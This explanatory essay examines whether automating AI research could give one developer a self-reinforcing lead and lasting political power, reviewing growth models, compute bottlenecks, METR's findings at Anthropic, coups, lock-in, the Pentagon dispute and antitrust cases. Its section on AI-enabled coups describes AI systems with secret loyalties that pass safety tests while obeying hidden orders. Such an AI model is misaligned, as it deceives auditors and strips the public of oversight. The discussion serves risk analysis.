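AI systems may soon do AI research themselves. Chips would then be the main limit on a developer, and each new model would help build a better one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the extreme case, in which years of progress take months or less. The paper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

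### How the loop works

An automated researcher is a copy of a trained model running on a developer's chips. If each copy needs two chips, a developer that sets aside 200,000 chips for research can run 100,000 copies, while a rival with half as many chips can run 50,000. If the copies find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the developer can run 200,000 copies on the same chips. It can also use what they learn to train a better model, whose copies are better at finding the next improvement.

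Better chips can drive a similar loop, but a new chip factory takes years to build, while a developer can start using a better model almost immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

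Several things could slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a training run can take three months or more. People may also have to do some of the work. If they still did a tenth of it at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the share of work that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, so this limit would rise over time.

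### A small lead under two kinds of growth

Suppose a leader starts at a capability level of 1.2 and a follower at 1.0. Under ordinary exponential growth, both improve by the same percentage in any period, so the leader stays 1.2 times as capable as the follower.

The result changes if a developer's growth rate rises with its capability, so that a developer twice as capable improves at twice the percentage rate. If A is capability, then dA/dt = A², and a developer that starts at A₀ reaches A₀/(1 − A₀t) at time t.

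| Time | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 to 1 |

The follower needs a sixth of a time unit to reach 1.2, where the leader began, and it reaches every later level exactly a sixth of a unit after the leader. If the unit is a year, the follower is always two months behind. The gap between their levels still grows, because the leader advances further in each successive two months.

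This model leaves out copying and trade. If the follower could copy whatever the leader had 0.05 time units earlier, it would be at 12 instead of 5 at time 0.8, and the lead would be only 2.5 to 1. A follower that bought access to the leader's AI could also use it to speed up its own work.

Physical limits matter even more for whether a lead lasts. The equation gives the leader infinite capability at time 0.83, which is impossible. If progress stopped at a capability of 30, the leader would reach it at time 0.8 and the follower at about 0.97, ending the lead. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use the time in between to gain something the follower could not get later.

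### Could a country or a company outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies the same kind of equation to whole economies. Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up, and the largest economy pulls away from the others. It could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

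Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could provide that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would rise from a third of theirs to eight-thirds, or about 73 per cent of the world total.

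No country can make everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to reproduce ASML's work before it could make advanced chips. But if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled at least once a year would soon recover.

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that followers can copy inventions without repeating the research, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the 20th century. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies competing for business would help a German manufacturer build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only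 through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version of this effort is a group of allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

Even then, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could still make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources and keep them after losing its technical lead.

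In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI compute, which its better software would let it use more productively. It would then have to own more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, which are worth about $400 trillion in total.

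No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that make more machines. Davidson supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that soon after AGI arrived, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

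He calls the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible, and later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has already improved explosively. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening for the whole period. Its monopoly may be just as hard to get, because the companies that own the chips it needs can sell them to others.

### When a few months might be enough

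Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a modest lead in time could give a project a decisive advantage even if it didn't outgrow the rest of the world. In the industrial era, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's might have been able to dominate them. If AI sped up progress tenfold, 30 years of progress would take three years. If AI sped it up a hundredfold, it would take less than four months, and companies have kept leads that long.

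By this reasoning, a four-month lag, roughly the average for open-weight models in early 2026, would equal eight months of ordinary progress if progress were twice as fast, more than three years if it were 10 times as fast, and 33 years if it were 100 times as fast.

Critics reply that faster progress could also shorten the lag. If AI helped followers understand leaked or stolen code ten times faster, a four-month lag might shrink to about 12 days. At ten times the old pace, the leader would make four months of ordinary progress in those 12 days, so its lead would be the same size as before. Kokotajlo answers that spying depends partly on people who spend years gaining trust inside an organisation, which AI may not speed up much. He also thinks one company can keep secrets from the rest of the world more easily than the rest of the world can keep secrets from that company.

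Stolen software is also much less useful to a follower without enough chips to run it. Leaks would therefore help a few large owners of compute keep up with one another more than they would help everyone else.

Another objection is that a leader needs to trade. If it keeps its technology to itself, it gives up revenue, and competitors that sell theirs can buy more chips. Kokotajlo points out that a project can run for years on money from investors or a parent company, as DeepMind did within Google. But if AI were making the whole economy grow very fast, a backer that could fund the project one year might be unable to keep up the next. A government would have less trouble, since it could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. A company could also sell access to its model without revealing how it works, as closed developers already do, although distillation lets competitors learn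 some of what it hides.

A company 30 years ahead differs from a country 30 years ahead because it would still depend on ordinary power stations and chip factories, most of them owned by others.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. Careful researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from each one, but they may still need a lot of compute to test the best ideas.

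Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the two inputs can largely replace each other. Below 1, each becomes nearly useless without more of the other. This table shows how much total research effort grows if labour increases, compute stays fixed and both start with equal weight:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
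| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could never more than double, however many automated researchers the developer ran.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the firms used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

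But the largest models also grew, so experiments close to their size took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a firm could run, instead of its raw compute, the elasticity fell to about −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace frontier experiments at all. In that case, automated research could lead to runaway progress only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers alone could cause it, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

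The data are too poor to show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much compute for research as for training, in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

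Whether automated AI research would make a lead permanent depends heavily on how small a useful experiment can be. If a developer could learn what it needed from a model a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. But as frontier models grew, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave.

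If labour can't replace experiments, a leader with 1.5 times its rival's compute has about 1.5 times the research effort, however good its automated researchers are. Runaway growth becomes less likely, but each firm's share of compute matters more, and a rival can limit the lead by buying or renting chips. If labour can replace experiments, a small advantage in the quality of AI researchers could compound, and extra chips would do less to help a rival catch up.

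### The threshold for self-sustaining growth

Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop must be for AI to keep accelerating its own progress, without any growth in staff or computing hardware. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of training methods and the effort put into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and assume that better methods have the same effect as more compute. The remaining quantity must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

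They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, which is a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points. The 16 points are the gap between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when it came out in February 2025, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The gain over the 16 points would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

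At 9 per cent, one point of improvement leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to 0.3 more, and so on until the effect fades. If nothing else changed, automated research would increase a developer's one-point lead until it levelled off at about 2.3 points.

The conclusion depends on the return to research, which Chan and colleagues cite as between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At 1.2 the threshold falls to about 13 per cent, and at 1.9 to about 8 per cent, slightly below the estimated gain. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and programming is only part of research. So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though the margin is uncertain and both groups expect the loop to strengthen. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if AI did all the research, returns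 stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. If AI cuts the first half by 90 per cent, the total falls from 100 to 55, and eliminating that half completely would only lower it to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. A leader could jump ahead during a spurt, but followers could catch up when it ended.

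Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains from better methods appear only when developers use large amounts of compute. If that holds, automated researchers could also produce better methods faster than developers could add the chips to use them.

### What Anthropic reported and what METR found

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it is self-reported. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share led by Claude rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. The company found no area in which Claude worked entirely on its own.

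Claude's share of research work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The amount of code written is an even worse measure. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims that the company's models improved 45 times as fast.

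Surveys have problems too. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, surveyed technical workers who thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but it gave reasons to doubt gains that large (METR, 2026). METR also criticised Anthropic's survey of its own staff for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR thought the results it reviewed provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

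METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic from the inside. Its researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

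AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, though METR was unsure of that number. If that figure is right, AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is only just compatible with Anthropic's earlier finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

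The estimate of 1.9 is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an earlier acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models.

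METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this finding.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent for each point only if the internal model scored no more than five points higher than Mythos 5. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 12 points between June and November, and a doubling over 12 points is only 6 per cent for each point. The comparison is rough because the internal model may have improved by a different amount.

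In its share filing, Anthropic told investors that using Claude internally was "further strengthening our leadership position". That would be true only if its rivals were speeding up less. If Anthropic improved at 1.9 times the old pace and its rivals stayed at the old pace, it would gain about 11 months of ordinary progress on them every year. If they sped up equally, its lead in months would stay the same, although the gap in capability could still grow.

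OpenAI is also trying to automate its research, and says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would be useful to other developers, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR studied only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable investigation of its competitors.

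## From market position to lasting political power

A company with a lead in AI that no competitor could close would be enormously rich, but it could not collect taxes, make arrests or declare war. ASML has a more complete monopoly than any AI developer, yet the Dutch government still decides whether it can sell its best machines to China. Even the largest companies are small next to a large country. According to Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, whereas the United States earns about a quarter.

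In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes you favour even when others resist. They call concentration extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, and nobody can then meaningfully contest or reverse the result. A temporary monopolist would not meet this test, nor would a dictator who takes over a country with the help of AI and falls five years later.

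A company or its leaders might turn market power into political power by influencing a government or seizing one. They might also simply benefit as everyone else loses the means to resist.

### Influence over governments

AI companies already spend money on politics, as other industries do. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. The companies' spending partly cancels out when they disagree, and would probably be more effective on an issue where their interests align, such as a tax on computing power. They could afford to spend far more, since Anthropic alone took in over $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

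A government can also come to depend on a supplier. Stead and Hobbs warn that a company controlling infrastructure that governments cannot do without could dictate terms and resist regulation. If a tax office ran on one company's models, a threat to withdraw them would be serious only if the office couldn't switch to another supplier. As long as rivals are only a few months behind, the office could move to a slightly weaker model, and its main loss would be the cost and disruption of switching.

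Advice may be a less obvious source of influence. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a company called Apex supplies the AI advisers for the council that oversees American AI. The president wants to block an Apex merger that would give the combined company 60 per cent of the country's AI compute. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States and would wreck the economy, so the president's proposal fails. The advice is biased towards Apex, but too subtly for weaker AI models to detect.

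A company might train such a bias into a model by accident. Hadshar says this kind of interference is the least studied part of her argument, and the scenario is not evidence that it happens. Officials could also check for bias by asking several companies' models the same question. That would work well unless one model was far better than the rest, or all the companies wanted the same answer.

### Seizing power with AI

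People who plan a coup normally need soldiers to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers' cooperation by doing their work. The argument concerns AI far more capable than today's systems, able to surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and to control robots that replace soldiers.

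Davidson and his co-authors describe three risk factors:

| Risk factor | How it would help a coup | Who could most easily use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | AI soldiers and officials obey one person, even when an order is illegal | Heads of state and military commanders |
| Secret loyalty | AI systems pass their safety tests but follow someone's hidden orders | Executives of an AI developer |
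| Exclusive access | A few people have much better AI for hacking, weapons and strategy than anyone else | Executives and senior officials |

Exclusive access depends most on how few developers there are. Rising costs could reduce how many can afford to compete, automated research could put one far ahead, and a government might merge the remaining developers into a single national project. Access could also narrow within the leading developer. Employees now use powerful models months before the public does, but a chief executive might keep full access and restrict the most dangerous abilities to a handful of people. If AI did the research, fewer researchers would need access, and fewer people could report what the company's leaders were doing.

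Exclusive access would make secret loyalties easier to hide, because auditors with weaker AI might not find them. The company with the best models would also be the obvious choice to design military systems. If most of those systems shared its software, a hacker who found a few flaws might take control of many of them at once.

Most of these plans require the military to have already automated much of its force. The exception is for a company to secretly build its own weapons, which is the most direct path from an AI lead to political control. This path is also the hardest to reconcile with Davidson's estimate that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrived. A private army that took years to build would be difficult to hide.

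Forethought replies that a coup may not need much force, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they kept other troops from intervening. That comparison probably overstates a company's chances, because soldiers may stand aside for fellow soldiers they expect to win but would have less reason to do so for a technology executive's drones.

Competition between developers would reduce the risk but not remove it. Even if there were five equally good companies, a president could commission any of them to build robots that put his commands above the law.

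Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at roughly 10 per cent over 30 years. This is a personal judgement. Past coups cannot support such a figure, because they used human soldiers and mostly took place in countries with weaker institutions. If the risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.35 per cent a year, but by his own argument most of it would come after AI had acquired the necessary abilities. The estimate also covers coups by presidents and generals, so the chance of a coup by an AI company must be lower.

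### Losing the power to refuse

Hadshar also describes a gradual route to concentrated power. Large projects have always needed many people, and someone had to pay and persuade them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Governments depend on people too, because healthy and productive citizens pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work, leaders would have less reason to care what everybody else wanted. Hadshar cites top AI researchers who give a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all human tasks by 2047.

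Suppose taxes on workers provide $80 of every $100 a government collects. A strike by half the workforce then costs it $40. If automation reduces the workers' share to $10, the same strike costs $5, and the government can ignore the strikers for much longer.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this idea beyond the economy. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. As AI replaces workers, writers and officials, each of these systems can drift from what people want and make the others harder to correct, even if nobody plans it and no AI system rebels. For example, companies that earn their money from automated production might fund political campaigns that protect it.

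Forethought compares the problem to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals become less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Democratic governments also take great care not to offend retired people, even though they do little paid work and can't usefully go on strike. So votes can protect people whose labour is not needed, but it is much less certain that they would still do so if almost nobody's labour was needed.

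Rapid economic growth could also weaken elections. An economy that doubled every year would be 16 times as large at the end of a four-year term as at the beginning, so voters would be judging decisions made in a very different world.

Twenty equally strong developers could together make human labour almost worthless, so this route to concentrated power does not require one dominant company. Market concentration matters more for who gets the money. Developers in fierce competition would pass much of the gain on to their customers through low prices, while a monopolist would keep it. A government might find one huge company easier to tax than twenty smaller ones, but it would then rely on that company for its income. In Hadshar's scenario, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032, which adds to their influence.

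### What could make the result last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions of years. They say much less about how likely such an institution is.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves later generations to argue about what its authors meant. An institution with AGI could instead store an AI system that had learned the founders' wishes in great detail, and ask it about each new case. The institution could keep copies of the system in many places and correct errors by comparing them. If each copy of a record independently had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent.

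Next, the institution would have to keep acting on those goals. If its AI systems continue to learn, their goals might slowly change. The institution could test them regularly, consult a fresh copy of the original system on difficult questions, or let many systems with different experiences vote. Voting removes random mistakes, but not a flaw that every copy inherited from the original. This part of the argument also assumes that developers have learned to align AI reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors say they are less certain about this part than about the others.

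Finally, the institution would have to survive external threats. They assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or that most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then monitor everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation. Hanson raised the same exception in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* and expected such competition in about a billion years.

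Past dictatorships ended for many reasons, so removing only one cause may not make a regime last much longer. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A ruler who did not age could still lose a war or face a revolt. To last for thousands of years, a regime would have to remove nearly every cause of failure at the same time.

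They also argue that a society with a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. The argument requires the state to be permanent. If a society also had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving each year, it would spend only half its time locked in over the long run.

In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill argues that a dominant country or company could write a constitution, give an AGI the goal of enforcing it, and build every police and military robot to obey it. It could periodically reload the original AGI to check that later systems still followed the text, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant. A regime that designed most of its population, whether AI systems or people, might need little surveillance because it could create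 citizens who approved of it.

MacAskill thinks control could last even without a single world ruler. Two countries could bind each other with a treaty enforced by AI systems. If new technology made territory very easy to defend, the existing division of power might last indefinitely. Leaders would also have more reason to hold on to power if they expected to live for centuries.

MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He did not calculate this from data, and the estimate depends on his view that AGI will probably arrive within decades. It also includes cases where good outcomes become locked in, since an institution that nobody could overthrow might protect free elections as easily as it might protect a tyrant.

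For an AI company, the assumption of uncontested dominance matters most, because the company would have to overcome its own government before it could use any of these methods to keep power.

### Force, law and territory

The East India Company governed much of India in the early 19th century and had its own army. But it held its powers under a charter from the British state, which took over its territories in 1858 after a rebellion. An AI company would start from a weaker position because its data centres are large, fixed and dependent on outside electricity, and they stand on land policed by a government.

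Governments can also buy into companies. In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would take a stake of about 10 per cent for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Intel had not yet received. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. But it can buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from selling them. That December the Commerce Department said it would put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up developing light sources for EUV machines.

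These stakes are weak evidence about government control over the dominant firms, because Intel is a minor supplier of AI chips and xLight is tiny. The government has more influence over Nvidia through export controls, which don't require it to own shares.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best test so far of whether the government controls leading AI firms or the reverse. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and asked that September for permission to put it to "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

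The talks collapsed, and on 27 February 2026 the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, military contractors had to cut commercial ties with the company.

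Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The threat to its other business was much larger, because so many companies sell to the military. Anthropic claims the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure.

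The government had issued two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the first "illegal and baseless" and found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also thought it important that Anthropic could in theory change the model through updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant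 the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly put safety limits on its product.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

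By late November neither side had got what it wanted. The government had not forced Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, nor had it ruined the company, which had completed a record share sale. But Anthropic had not stopped the government from finding other suppliers, and it needed the courts to protect it from further punishment. A company in a country without independent courts would have had a much weaker defence.

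The Pentagon depended on Claude for a while. It reportedly kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had failed, though this claim comes from CNBC by way of a weak source, Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it no longer used Claude for "war activities". The dependence evidently slowed the Pentagon's move away from Claude but gave Anthropic no lasting hold over it.

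The result might have been different if Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model. Its refusal would have hurt the military more, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to take control of the company.

### When concentration strengthens the state

Michael welcomed the appeals court's ruling because he did not want a private company's opinions in the chain of command. There is a democratic case for his view, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Forethought, however, recommends that developers write limits on government use into their contracts and train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, because officials may themselves attempt a coup. A developer's power to alter a model can protect the public from a president, but it can also give a company executive secret control of an army.

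A concentrated industry may be more useful to a government than to the companies in it. If only a few companies develop AI, a president who wants to direct its development has to persuade or threaten only a few executives. Hadshar acknowledges that stricter government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. A single national project could be even worse, since it would put the best AI, the army and the law under the same leadership.

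Having more suppliers does not automatically solve this. Suppose each company has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing an improper order. A government with one supplier would be refused 80 per cent of the time. A government with five needs only one to agree, and all five would refuse only 33 per cent of the time. The limits one company places on its model are therefore a weak safeguard in a competitive market.

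If the government instead needs all five companies, the chance that they all agree is about 0.03 per cent. This is one reason to build military systems with AI from several independent developers and to divide control so that no single part is enough for a coup, as Forethought proposes. In practice, the companies' decisions would not be independent, because the same threat or war could lead them all to agree.

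The government would also have to accept such a rule for its own forces. Davidson and his co-authors hope that powerful people will agree to limits before they know who will be able to seize control. A president who already commands the army may think that he will be able to, which would give him less reason to agree.

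## Whether governments can undo a dominant position

Competition authorities can block a merger, forbid a business practice, fine a company, or ask a court to break it up. Governments can also build their own computers, make suppliers treat all customers equally, or decide who may buy chips. If any of these measures could end a company's lead, the company does not have lock-in, however large its market share. But a legal power that takes 20 years to use may achieve little in an industry whose computing capacity more than doubles every year.

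### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The price is about $12.93 billion. Investors will get roughly $11.9 billion, and employees who join Nvidia will get up to $1 billion in shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue, but Nvidia makes that much profit in 18 days at its October rate.

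The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point" for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia could benefit from that position without shutting anyone out. Developers often run downloaded models with Hugging Face's own software, so they have a reason to buy whichever chips it supports best. Suppose a better model came out every four months, and each ran at full speed on Nvidia's chips from the first day but took three months to do so on AMD's. AMD would then be at a disadvantage for three-quarters of each model's useful life.

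Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that "Nvidia compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". Critics cited by The Indian Express pointed out that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects neutrality to be the central issue in the antitrust reviews. A regulator could make the pledge a binding condition, but it would need to define equal treatment and hire engineers to check it.

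The Justice Department is also continuing a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Joe Biden. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. During a shortage, such an offer can work better than a discount, and a company that sells only networking equipment can't match it. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked whether Nvidia had arranged its $20 billion licensing deal with Groq to avoid antitrust law (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to*, 2026).

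By 1 December the department had not announced a decision on Hugging Face. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face gave no further details of the deal's status during Nvidia's change of leadership in November.

It is hard to tell whether the administration wants to restrain Nvidia. President Donald Trump has disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares. He and Vice-President JD Vance helped get Jensen Huang reinstated as CEO in November, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that administration officials also offered the company assurances. NDTV found no indication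 that Trump was involved in the antitrust investigation.

Blocking a merger is much easier than undoing one later. Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission sued to reverse that purchase and a later one. A judge ruled against the commission in November 2025, partly because Meta was by then competing with TikTok.

### Deals too small for Brussels

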